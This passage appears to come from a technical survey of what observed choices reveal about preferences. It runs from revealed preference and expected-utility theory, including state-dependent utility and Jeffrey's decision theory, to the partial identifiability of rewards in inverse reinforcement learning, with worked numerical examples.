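Suppose the single consumer also faces a second new budget, with prices $(2,3)$ and 20 to spend. If we consider each new budget separately, the old data allow the purchase $(5,3)$ on the first, since 5 lies between 2 and 6, and $(2.5,\,5)$ on the second. But at prices $(1,1)$ the bundle $(2.5,\,5)$ costs 7.5, so a consumer who spends 8 on $(5,3)$ must strictly prefer $(5,3)$. At prices $(2,3)$ the bundle $(5,3)$ costs 19, so a consumer who spends 20 on $(2.5,\,5)$ must strictly prefer $(2.5,\,5)$. No utility function therefore fits both purchases.

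The remedy is to add all the new purchases to the record at once and require one utility function to explain everything in it. Kitamura and Stoye cite Adams (2019), which develops this for a single consumer. For a population, they note that joint bounds can be considerably tighter than the separate ones combined, and that the extremes of the separate bounds may not be possible together. A forecaster who bounds a demand curve one price at a time therefore can't assume that every curve within the bounds is possible. The same problem can arise within one budget. Kitamura and Stoye's bounds on the share of people who buy at most some quantity hold for one quantity at a time, and the curve that joins all the upper limits may not describe any possible population.

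## People choosing between gambles

When outcomes are certain, a consumer's purchases reveal only how they rank bundles, and a ranking is not enough to predict choices between gambles. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) illustrates this with an agent who can play safe or take a risk that ends in a win or a loss. If the reward for winning is positive, the agent prefers winning to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to losing, but the risk is worth taking only if that reward is at least 10. The agent ranks the three outcomes the same way whether the reward is 5 or 50, so an observer can tell which it is only by seeing choices that involve chance.

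### What complete preferences settle

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s how much such choices can reveal. A lottery $p$ gives each prize $x$ a probability $p(x)$. Suppose a person can rank every pair of lotteries, and does so transitively. Suppose also that a preference for $p$ over $q$ survives when we mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportions (independence), and that no prize is so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else (continuity). Then some utility function $u$ satisfies

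$$p\succsim q\iff \sum_x p(x)u(x)\ \ge\ \sum_x q(x)u(x),$$

and any other function that does so has the form $au+b$ with $a$ positive. The scale $a$ and the origin $b$ affect no choice, so the utility is point-identified and the observer can predict the choice from any menu of lotteries, apart from ties.

The usual way to measure $u$ is the standard gamble. We set the utility of 5,000 euros at 1 and of nothing at 0, then ask a person what chance of winning the 5,000 would be as good as a certain 300. If the answer is 20 per cent, $u(300)=0.2$. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, put eight such questions to each of 15 people, with certain amounts from 10 to 2,000 euros, and joined the answers with straight lines. The straight lines are an assumption, because an increasing utility can follow any increasing path between two measured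 amounts.

People usually have to choose without being told the probabilities. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed how to infer both the probabilities and the utilities from an agent's choices. The agent chooses between acts, where an act $f$ yields the outcome $f(s)$ in state of the world $s$. If the agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, the agent ranks acts by their expected utility $\sum_s p(s)u(f(s))$. The probability $p$ is unique, and $u$ is unique up to scale and origin, provided that an outcome has the same utility in every state.

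Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains how much rests on that proviso. Take any other probability $q$ that gives every state a positive chance, and let the utility of an outcome depend on the state through $u_s(x)=\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}u(x)$. Then

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))=\sum_s q(s)\,u_s(f(s)).$$

Every act has the same value under both descriptions, so both predict the same choice from every menu of acts, observed or not. Choices between acts therefore cannot show which description is right.

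In an example Baccelli adapts, two currencies trade one for one if some event happens, and otherwise the second is worth twice as much as the first. Someone is indifferent between winning a sum in the first currency if the event happens and winning the same sum if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that the first currency has a constant value infers that the event has a probability of one half. An observer who assumes that the second has a constant value infers one third.

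Other theorists let the utility of a prize depend on which event occurs. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, obtain a version of Savage's theory that allows this by removing his axiom that a person who would rather bet on one event than another does so whatever the prize. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, find that the probabilities are not unique when utility depends on events, and offer an economic argument for choosing one set of them.

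In Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the central theorem in the 1960s, people rank propositions, such as "it rains" or "I take the umbrella". The desirability $d$ of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. If $P$ and $d$ represent a person's ranking, so do

$$P'(X)=P(X)\,\big(c\,d(X)+e\big),\qquad d'(X)=\frac{a\,d(X)+b}{c\,d(X)+e},$$

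where $ae-bc$ is positive, $c\,d(X)+e$ is positive for every $X$ with a positive probability, and $c\,d(X)+e$ equals 1 for the proposition that is certain to be true. If $c=0$, only the scale and origin of desirability change. Otherwise the probabilities change too. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, with desirabilities of −1/2 and 1/2. With $a=c=e=1$ and $b=0$, rain has a probability of 1/4 and a desirability of −1, and dry weather has 3/4 and 1/3. The probability is unique only if desirability has no upper or lower limit. Still, the freedom is narrower than under state-dependent utility, where any $q$ will do. Here a single number, $c$, governs how the probabilities can shift.

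### An umbrella and a weather forecast

Ann thinks rain has a probability of 1/2. Compared with leaving her umbrella at home, taking it gains her 4 units of utility if it rains and costs her 2 if it stays dry. Ben thinks rain has a probability of 1/4, and his umbrella gains him 8 in the rain and costs him 4/3 in the dry. Each of them values taking the umbrella at 1:

$$\tfrac12\cdot 4-\tfrac12\cdot 2=1,\qquad \tfrac14\cdot 8-\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac43=1.$$

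The match arises because probability times stake is 2 for rain and −1 for dry weather for both Ann and Ben. If every one of Ben's utilities is twice Ann's in the rain and two thirds of hers in dry weather, the two rank every act alike. An observer who sees only the choices then can't tell whether they are Ann's or Ben's.

Now a forecaster announces that the probability of rain is 1/4, and the agent adopts that figure. Ann leaves her umbrella at home, since taking it is now worth $\frac14\cdot4-\frac34\cdot2=-\frac12$. Ben already believed the figure, so he still takes his. The predicted choice set therefore contains both actions.

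We can work out when a forecast has this effect. An agent with the same products of probability and stake who starts from a belief $q$ has stakes of $2/q$ in the rain and $-1/(1-q)$ in the dry. After adopting an announced probability $t$, they take the umbrella if

$$\frac{t}{1-t}>\frac12\cdot\frac{q}{1-q},$$

that is, if the announced odds of rain are more than half the odds they gave before. Ann's threshold is a probability of 1/3 and Ben's is 1/7. If $q$ could be anything between 0 and 1, no announcement short of certainty gives a definite prediction. If the observer knows that $q$ was between 1/4 and 1/2, an announcement above 1/3 predicts the umbrella and one below 1/7 predicts no umbrella.

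Ann and Ben would still make the same choices after conditioning on the same evidence. Suppose they both know that the morning sky is clear before one in four rainy days and three in four dry days. On seeing a clear sky, Ann lowers her probability of rain from 1/2 to 1/4, the forecaster's figure, and leaves her umbrella at home. But Ben lowers his from 1/4 to 1/10. Taking his umbrella is now worth $\frac1{10}\cdot8-\frac9{10}\cdot\frac43=-0.4$ to him, so he leaves it at home too.

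Conditioning multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of the evidence in that state, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The products 2 and −1 become 1/2 and −3/4 for both people, and the rescaling doesn't change which action is better. Ann and Ben chose differently after the announcement because both adopted the announced probability after starting from different ones. If they had treated the announcement as evidence, with the same likelihoods, they would have kept choosing alike. An observer predicting the effect of a forecast therefore needs to know how people use forecasts, as well as what they did before. Conditioning doesn't make the two descriptions predict different choices in Jeffrey's theory either, because they remain related by a transformation of the same form.

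The observer could ask Ann and Ben how likely rain is, but economists who want to infer beliefs from choices alone don't accept the answers as data. Baccelli reports a common view that, without such answers, choices can identify beliefs only if the person choosing can influence the events. For instance, if Ann and Ben could set the chance of rain at 1/4, their umbrella choices would differ as they did after the forecast. He argues that such influence may be sufficient but is not necessary, and that the problem is more specific to expected utility than the literature has assumed. The problem doesn't arise for someone who only wants to predict bets while beliefs stay the same, because both descriptions predict the same bets.

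### One recorded choice and one assumption

Observers rarely have a complete ranking. Suppose we know only that someone preferred 40 euros for certain to an even chance of 100 euros or nothing. With $u(0)=0$ and $u(100)=1$, this tells us that $u(40)$ is at least 0.5. Suppose we also assume that $u$ is concave, so that each extra euro adds no more utility than the one before, which amounts to assuming that the person never seeks risk for its own sake. Since 70 lies halfway between 40 and 100,

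$$u(70)\ \ge\ \tfrac12u(40)+\tfrac12u(100)\ \ge\ 0.75.$$

We can therefore predict that this person will take a certain 70 over a 74 per cent chance of 100.

Neither the recorded choice nor concavity is enough alone to predict that the person will refuse the gamble. A utility with $u(40)=0.5$ and $u(70)=0.6$ fits the recorded choice but isn't concave, and it predicts that the person will take the gamble. The straight line $u(x)=x/100$ also predicts this. It is concave but doesn't fit the recorded choice, because it gives 40 euros a utility of only 0.4.

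The same prediction follows without any numbers for utility. A risk-averse person likes a certain 70 at least as much as an even chance of 40 or 100, which has the same average. The person preferred 40 to an even chance of 100 or nothing, so by independence, replacing the 40 in the first gamble with that lottery makes the gamble no better. The new gamble is a 75 per cent chance of 100, which is better than a 74 per cent chance, so the person prefers the certain 70 to a 74 per cent chance of 100.

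If the gamble offers a 75 to 100 per cent chance of 100 euros, we can't rule out either the gamble or the certain 70 euros. The lowest concave utility that fits is a straight line from 0 to 40 euros and another from 40 to 100, so its $u(70)$ is 0.75. But someone who cares very little about money beyond the first 40 euros also fits, and for them $u(70)$ is close to 1. We can rule that person out if our chooser also took a 90 per cent chance of 100 over a certain 70, because $u(70)$ is then at most 0.9. By concavity, $u(40)$ is then at most 0.8, so we can predict that they would take an 85 per cent chance of 100 over a certain 40.

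With a finite list of prizes, a computer can do this for any pair of lotteries $p$ and $q$. Each recorded choice gives a linear inequality in the unknown values $u(x)$, and so does each condition for concavity. We use linear programming to find the smallest and largest values of $\sum_x(p(x)-q(x))u(x)$ over all the utilities that satisfy these inequalities. We predict $p$ if the smallest value is positive and $q$ if the largest is negative. Otherwise we can't rule out either.

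### Preferences that every utility shares

Two standard rules cover the case in which the observer has no recorded choices and only a general assumption about utility. Let $F_p(x)$ be the probability that lottery $p$ pays $x$ or less. First-order stochastic dominance holds when $F_p(x)\le F_q(x)$ for every $x$, so that $p$ always offers at least as good a chance of exceeding any given amount. This is exactly the condition under which every increasing utility ranks $p$ at least as high as $q$. Second-order dominance is the corresponding condition for utilities that are also concave:

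$$\int_{-\infty}^{t}F_p(x)\,dx\ \le\ \int_{-\infty}^{t}F_q(x)\,dx\quad\text{for every }t.$$

A certain 70 has neither first-order nor second-order dominance over a 74 per cent chance of 100. First-order dominance fails because the gamble is more likely to pay more than 70. Second-order dominance requires the integral of the cumulative distribution to be no larger for the certain 70 than for the gamble, but up to 100 it is 30 for the certain 70 and 26 for the gamble. The recorded choice rules out the utilities that favour the gamble, and all those that remain favour the certain 70.

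Robert Aumann asked in 1962 what becomes of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory if a person can't rank every pair of lotteries. He found conditions under which a single utility function agrees with every ranking the person does make. However, that function also ranks the pairs the person leaves open. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, avoid this by using a set of utilities $U$:

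$$p\succsim q\iff \sum_x p(x)u(x)\ge\sum_x q(x)u(x)\ \text{ for every }u\in U.$$

This is a multi-utility representation. Dubra and colleagues prove that one exists under the standard axioms other than completeness if the prizes form a compact metric space, such as all amounts from 0 to 100 euros. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* shows that a condition called mixture continuity is enough for such a representation to exist when the space of options has countably many dimensions, but not when it has uncountably many.

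Both kinds of stochastic dominance have this form. For first-order dominance $U$ contains all increasing utilities, and for second-order dominance it contains all increasing concave ones. Our observer's predictions about the person who took the 40 euros have it too, with the concave utilities for which $u(40)\ge0.5$. But the set means something different there. That person may know exactly what they want, and the gaps are in the observer's knowledge, which more data could fill. If the gaps are in the person's own preferences, more data won't fill them. (How to choose on someone's behalf when the utilities disagree is a separate problem.)

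Preferences between pairs of lotteries don't completely determine the set of utilities $U$. Adding averages of the utilities in $U$ doesn't change any comparison between two lotteries, but it can add an option to the predicted choice set on a longer menu, as it did for the action worth 0.6 under each of two utilities.

### Learning attitudes to risk from a sequence of choices

Lazzati and Metelli bring attitudes to risk into inverse reinforcement learning, which usually assumes that an agent maximises its average total reward. They assume instead that the observer knows the reward, such as money, and that the agent maximises the expected utility of the total:

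$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[U\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big)\Big].$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and $U$ is continuous and strictly increasing, with $U(0)=0$ and $U(H)=H$. If nothing in the environment is random, the path with the largest total reward maximizes every such $U$, so behaviour there doesn't show the agent's attitude to risk.

Because $U$ applies to the total, the best action can depend on what the agent has already earned. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a person who can take 50 euros for certain or gamble on 150 euros or nothing. They expect most people who already have 1,000 euros to gamble, and most people who have nothing to take the 50. A policy that depends only on the current state can't represent this behaviour.

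They then prove that an arbitrarily chosen compatible $U$ might not correctly predict what the agent does in a new environment. In their example, the agent has two actions, here called X and Y, and picks X. The probabilities for Y then change.

| | Total 0 | Total 0.25 | Total 0.75 | Total 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances under X, before and after | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Chances under Y, before | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
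| Chances under Y, after | 70% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| A utility that predicts Y after the change | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
| A utility that predicts X after the change | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

Both utilities make X the better action before the change. Afterwards, Y is worth 0.597 under both, while X is worth 0.505 under the utility that assigns 0.02 to a total of 0.75 and 0.7475 under the one that assigns it 0.99. The two utilities have no optimal policy in common, so an observer who learned only one of them could make wrong predictions from the first step.

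The agent's choice of X implies only that $U(0.25)+U(0.75)$ is at most $U(1)$. After the change, X is better if that sum is more than a fifth of $U(1)$, and Y is better if it is less, so the original choice doesn't determine which is better now. An observer who assumed the agent was risk-averse would predict X. But X and Y originally had the same average and X was riskier, so a risk-averse agent could choose X only if $U$ were a straight line between 0 and 1. The prediction would therefore depend on the observer's decision to treat the agent as neutral to risk over that range.

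Changing the rewards can have the same effect, even when the utilities are close. Lazzati and Metelli give two compatible utilities that agree at totals of 0.5 and 1.5 and differ only at 1, where the first is 0.9 and the second is 0.8. With the new rewards, one action is worth 0.8 under both utilities. The other is worth 0.81 under the first and 0.72 under the second, so the two utilities predict different actions.

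Even in the original environment, a machine that imitates the agent can do badly by maximising an arbitrary compatible utility. In another of their examples, the agent chooses a certain total of 0.5 over a 9 per cent chance of 1. One compatible utility values the two options equally, so a machine that maximises it may take the gamble. Under another compatible utility, the certain total is worth 1.099 and the gamble 0.099. If that is the agent's real utility, the machine has given up almost all the utility the agent could have had. An observer predicting the agent's choice could keep both actions in the predicted choice set, but the machine has to pick one.

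Observing the agent in more environments can narrow the set of utilities that fit. Lazzati and Metelli prove that $U$ is unique if the observer sees all the agent's optimal policies for every possible reward and set of probabilities. Their proof uses a series of standard gambles, varying the chance in each until the agent finds both actions optimal. Each such tie gives an equation for $U$. Nobody will ever have that much data, but the proof shows that the environments worth observing are those that bring the agent close to indifference.

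Lazzati and Metelli tested the model on 15 members of their laboratory with a game of five moves and four levels. A player starts on the second level. Staying put pays 0, 30, 100 or 500 euros a move, depending on the level. Trying to climb pays nothing and succeeds one time in three. A third action pays twice as much as staying, but above the lowest level it carries a one-in-five chance of dropping a level. The participants knew these rules and said what they would do at various levels, moves and amounts already won.

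Ten of the 15 players changed their action depending on how much they had already won, even at the same level and move. A player who maximised average winnings would have no reason to do this, so it counts against the usual models. It is weaker evidence for this model, because someone who is inconsistent or has a target in mind might behave the same way. The other five were not necessarily neutral to risk, since some curved utilities imply the same attitude to a gamble however much the player has already won.

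One of Lazzati and Metelli's algorithms fits a utility to a player by starting from a guess and computing the best policy for it. It then lowers the utility of totals that this policy reaches more often than the player does, and raises the utility of totals it reaches less often. It adjusts the result to keep the utility increasing and not too steep, then repeats. For the tenth participant, Lazzati and Metelli started the algorithm from a square-root curve, a straight line and a quadratic curve. It converged to different utilities with much the same shape, and they attribute the algorithm's behaviour partly to the large number of utilities that fit play in a single environment. Anyone using one of these curves to forecast the participant's choices in a different game would need to check whether the others gave the same forecast.

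A second algorithm suits that check better. For any proposed utility, it estimates how far the player's behaviour falls short of the best possible under that utility. It accepts the utility if the total shortfall across environments is below a chosen limit. With enough data, it has a high probability of correctly classifying every sufficiently smooth utility whose total shortfall isn't too close to the limit. If the limit is above zero, the accepted utilities form an outer region. An observer can take a sample of them and check whether they predict different choices in the new environment.

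## Rewards inferred from behaviour in one environment

In the laboratory game with five moves and four levels, the observer knew what every move paid and had to infer each player's attitude to risk. Most inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes the attitude to risk and infers the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with first stating the problem formally, in 2000. Ng and Russell considered an agent whose reward depends only on the state it is in.

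### When an observed policy is optimal

Suppose the environment has finitely many states and the observer knows the transition probabilities. Write $r$ for the list of rewards, one for each state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows the observed policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ the matrix when it takes action $a$ in every state. The value of following $\pi$ satisfies

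$$V=r+\gamma P_\pi V,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when the agent can't gain by departing from it for a single step. An agent that takes $a$ once and then returns to $\pi$ gets the same reward in its current state, so only the next state matters. The departure doesn't pay if $P_\pi V$ is at least $P_aV$ in every state. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

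$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

The compatible set contains every $r$ that satisfies these inequalities. As with utilities, it includes every constant reward, such as zero in every state, because a constant reward makes the left-hand side zero for any policy.

Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing the reward that makes the observed action beat the next best by the widest margin. Their rule maximises

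$$\sum_s\Big[Q(s,\pi(s))-\max_{a\ne\pi(s)}Q(s,a)\Big]-\lambda\sum_s|r(s)|$$

over the rewards that satisfy the condition and lie within a fixed range. The second term favours rewards that are zero in most states. A computer can solve this as a linear programme, but the rule is a heuristic, since nothing in the data implies that the agent's alternatives were much worse.

Suppose an agent can move from its starting state to A, B or C, where it then stays, and it chooses A. The condition requires only that A's reward is at least as high as B's and C's. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and $\lambda$ is small, the margin rule assigns 1 to A and −1 to both B and C. Now suppose the agent must choose between going to C for certain and taking a road that leads to A with probability 0.1 and to B otherwise. Under the margin rule's rewards, we would predict that it takes the road, which is worth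 −0.8 a step on average, against −1 for C. But rewards of 1 for A, −1 for B and 0.9 for C also satisfy the condition, and under those we would predict that it chooses C.

The set of compatible rewards grows if the reward can depend on the action as well as the state. A reward of 1 for the observed action in each state, and 0 for any other action, always fits. An agent with this reward would repeat its old actions in any environment with the same states and actions. The observer therefore can't rule out this behaviour in any such environment without assuming something about what the agent cares about.

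### What noisy choice adds

An agent that always takes its best action reveals nothing about how much better that action is than the others, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. Softmax choice does reveal this, because the agent chooses a slightly worse action more often than a much worse one. In the machine-learning version, called maximum causal entropy, the agent's values satisfy

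$$V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma},\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V(s').$$

The softmax rule then becomes $\pi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\sigma}$. Taking logarithms and substituting for $Q$ gives

$$r(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V(s').$$

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this formula describes the whole compatible set. For any function $V$, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has $V$ as its value function. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Choosing $V(s)$ supplies the one remaining number for each state.

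We can now see the full range of predictions for the agent who chose L when L led to A, before the two destinations were swapped. Once there, the agent has nothing left to decide, so the swap doesn't affect $V(A)$ or $V(B)$. The formula gives

$$\log\frac{\pi'(L)}{\pi'(R)}=\log\frac{\pi(L)}{\pi(R)}-\frac{2\gamma}{\sigma}\big(V(A)-V(B)\big),$$

where $\pi'$ is the policy after the swap. With $\sigma=1$, the reward for the act of choosing L has $V(A)=V(B)$ and the reward for being in A has $\gamma(V(A)-V(B))=1$, which gives the 73 and 27 per cent found earlier. Other values of $V(A)-V(B)$ produce every probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the observer can't predict anything about how often the agent will pick L.

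The simplest member of the compatible set has $V=0$ everywhere, which makes the reward $\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)$. In a new environment with the same states and actions, $V=0$ still solves the equations, whatever the transition probabilities. Under this reward, the agent would therefore choose each action in a given state with the same probability as before. Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly treat the value function as constant, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator doesn't look ahead.

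A deadline can remove the ambiguity without a second environment. Suppose the reward is the same at every step, the observer knows any final reward, and the record shows how the agent behaves with each number of steps left. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is then unique up to a constant, provided that every state is possible just before the deadline and that different sequences of actions vary enough in how long they keep the agent in each state. The proof doesn't cover the swap example, because the agent can't return to the start, but the agent's last move still helps distinguish the two rewards. With one move left, an agent who cares about the place picks L half the time, because it will never collect a reward for being in A, while one who cares about the act still picks L 73 per cent of the time.

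### Potential shaping

In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a change to a reward that never changes the optimal policy. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then add the following to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Potential shaping gives the agent extra reward when it arrives in a state with a high potential and takes that reward back when it leaves. Over a whole run the additions cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. The agent's choices can't affect this term, so shaping doesn't change them. Engineers use shaping to speed up training, because it lets them reward an agent for progress before it reaches the goal.

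Shaping links the two rewards in the swap example. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there is no discounting and the run ends after one step in A or B. Let A have a potential of 1 and everything else, including the end, a potential of 0.

| Move | Reward for being in A | Added by shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to A, by L | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Start to B, by R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to the end | 1 | −1 | 0 |
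| B to the end | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the reward for the act of choosing L. (If the agent stays in A forever, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1/9 per step, a potential of 10/9 at A has the same effect.) Shaping also explains the formula for the compatible set. Every member is $\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)$ shaped by the potential $-V$, with the shaping term averaged over the possible next states.

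Ng, Harada and Russell's result holds for any transition probabilities, but the shaping term depends on where the agent arrives, so it must be recalculated after the swap. The bonus of 1 then moves to R, and the shaped reward still predicts R. The two rewards predict different choices because the observer has written down "1 for L", which ties the bonus to an action based on its old destination. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify this as the reason why a reward learned in one environment can fail in another.

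### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to a reward leave each kind of data unchanged. Besides shaping, they define redistribution, which alters the rewards for different next states while keeping the expected reward of each action the same. For example, if an action is equally likely to lead to either of two states, a reward of 1 in both gives the agent the same reason to take it as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other. They then ask whether the remaining ambiguity matters to someone who only wants an optimal policy for the same environment. All the results assume unlimited data from an agent or judge that behaves exactly as modelled.

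| What the observer sees | What can still vary | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| How often the agent takes each action, under softmax choice | Shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| The total reward of each complete run | Shaping with zero potential at the start; rewards for moves the agent can never reach | Yes |
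| How often a softmax judge prefers one stretch of behaviour to another | Rewards for impossible moves | Yes |
| Which stretch a judge without noise prefers | Rewards for impossible moves, the scale and, in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero | Not always |

A noisy softmax judge is more informative than a perfectly reliable one because its error rate shows how far apart two rewards are, as well as which is higher. The order alone is not enough to predict a choice that involves chance, as with the agent whose reward for winning could be 5 or 50. Skalse and colleagues stress that the noisy judge's advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

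An optimal policy requires only the best action in each state, but a forecaster may also want to know what the agent would do if its best option disappeared. Skalse and Abate show that softmax data determine how the agent ranks all its policies in the observed environment, while data on optimal actions generally do not. Suppose an agent goes to A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent, and A then closes. Under softmax choice, every compatible reward implies that the agent will now choose B 75 per cent of the time. If an optimal agent had always gone to A, the observer couldn't rule out either B or C as its next choice. Closing A removes an option without changing the transition probabilities of the remaining actions, so the ambiguity in the softmax data doesn't affect the prediction.

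### When the transition probabilities change

Changing the transition probabilities has a very different effect. Let $p$ be the old probabilities and $p'$ the new ones, and write down any list of numbers $\mathcal L(s,a)$, one for each state and action. Skalse and colleagues prove that, whatever the true reward $R_1$, redistribution can turn it into a reward $R_2$ for which

$$\sum_{s'}p'(s'\mid s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s')=\mathcal L(s,a)$$

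for every state and action where $p$ and $p'$ differ. Under the old probabilities, $R_2$ gives every action the same expected reward as $R_1$, so it fits the old behaviour equally well. Under the new ones, the expected reward of any action whose consequences have changed can be anything.

The proof treats each state and action separately. The rewards for the possible next states must have the right average under $p$ and the chosen average under $p'$. This gives two linear equations, which always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. Suppose an action has a reward of 1 and leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the probability of the first state then rises to 51 per cent. Rewards of −5,049 for reaching the first state and 5,051 for reaching the second still average 1 under the old probabilities, but average −100 under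 the new ones.

The predicted choice set therefore always includes the changed action, because some compatible reward makes it very attractive. But the observer can't be sure the agent will take it, because another compatible reward makes it very unattractive. The theorem doesn't show that an action's expected reward can vary freely when its consequences stay the same, although the action's total value may still change if it leads to states where something else has changed.

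Most people would regard rewards of −5,049 and 5,051 as absurd for an action whose expected reward used to be 1, and we can sometimes exclude them by assuming that rewards are bounded. If all rewards lie between −10 and 10, the shift from 50 to 51 per cent can change the action's expected reward by at most 0.2. The bound is useful when choices follow a softmax rule with a known noise parameter, which fixes the scale of the rewards. It doesn't help if the agent always maximises expected reward, because we can then divide every reward by a thousand without changing any choice.

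Skalse and Abate also find that inferred rewards can be unreliable after even a small change to the environment. They measure how differently two rewards rank the policies in an environment, from 0 for the same ranking to a maximum of 1. If the transition probabilities differ at even one state and action, compatible rewards can be a distance of 1 apart in the new environment, whatever the true reward. The measure ignores the magnitude of rewards, so it treats the absurd rewards like any others.

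These theorems rely on rewards that can depend on the next state. If the reward can depend only on the current state and action, redistribution is impossible, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Shaping may still be possible, and in an environment without chance all shaping is possible, because the current state and action determine the next state. The swap example involves no chance, and its rewards don't depend on the next state, yet its prediction is still undetermined.

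A change in the discount factor can also invalidate a prediction, even if every transition stays the same. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each step in A. Another gives the same, plus 9 for moving to B and −1 for each step there. With a discount factor of 0.9, L is worth 9 and R is worth 0 under both. If the factor falls to 0.8, L is worth 4 under both, while R is worth 0 under the first reward and 5 under the second. The second reward's additions come from a potential of 10 at B, and they cancel only at the discount factor used to calculate them. Skalse and Abate prove that the same problem arises for any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions never affect where it goes next.

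### Why most of the work stays in one environment

Researchers often use inverse reinforcement learning to make a machine do what an expert did in the same setting. Skalse and Abate observe that the inferred reward doesn't have to match the expert's real intentions for this purpose. Researchers usually test an algorithm by giving it demonstrations, training an agent on the reward it infers, and measuring how well the agent performs the same task in the same environment. A reward for repeating the expert's actions can therefore get a perfect score. Fu and colleagues ran such a test to compare their work with earlier results, and remarked that it amounts in a sense to "testing on the training set".

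The theory has a similar emphasis, since researchers commonly treat two rewards as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in a fixed environment. By that standard the ambiguity in softmax data is harmless, and Skalse and Abate describe it as unproblematic as long as the environment doesn't change. This result is useful for training a machine to do the same job in the same place. But the definition counts the reward for being in A and the reward for choosing L as equivalent, even though they have different optimal policies after the swap.

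The demonstrations usually come from one environment, such as a single simulator, so researchers have no record of what the expert would do in another. To test whether the inferred reward transfers, they need an expert whose true reward they already know, usually a simulated one they trained themselves.

Researchers in the field are also interested in other environments, so the emphasis on one environment is much clearer in their tests and definitions than in their stated aims. Cao and colleagues open their paper with the economist Robert Lucas's warning that people's decision rules change when policy changes, and say that they want to predict actions in other settings. To do this, they look for conditions that identify the reward, which is more than a definite prediction requires. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward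 Centroids*, start from the fact that compatible rewards can lead to different policies in a new environment. They cite many researchers who have tried to shrink the compatible set with more data or stronger assumptions.

### An algorithm built for transfer

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, to recover rewards that would still work after the environment changed. It trains two models against each other. One is a policy that tries to behave like the expert. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a given move came from the expert:

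$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

Here $g$ is the estimated reward and $h$ is meant to absorb any shaping. If training succeeds, the policy matches the expert's and the discriminator can do no better than a coin toss, so $D$ is one half and $f$ equals $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Rearranging gives

$$g(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+h(s)-\gamma h(s').$$

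This is the formula for the compatible set, with $\sigma=1$, a deterministic next state, and $h$ in place of $V$. Training the two models against each other therefore doesn't determine $h$, which can be any function as long as $g$ compensates.

Fu and colleagues settle this by assuming that $g$ depends only on the state. They prove that if the expert's true reward also depends only on the state, the recovered reward equals it up to a constant and predicts the same policy under any transition probabilities. In the swap example, the assumption makes the reward at the start the same for L and R. This fixes $\gamma(V(A)-V(B))$ at 1 and gives a single forecast of 27 per cent. They also prove a converse, that a reward can predict the right policy under all transition probabilities only if it depends on the state alone.

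The environment must also link every state to every other. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links joins them. To see why this matters, suppose every action takes the agent from a daytime state to a night-time state or back again. If we add 1 to the reward of each daytime state and subtract $1/\gamma$ from that of each night-time state, the changes cancel over each day and the night that follows, so behaviour stays the same. Yet the original and altered rewards both depend only on the state, and they may predict different choices in a new environment where the agent can remain in daytime.

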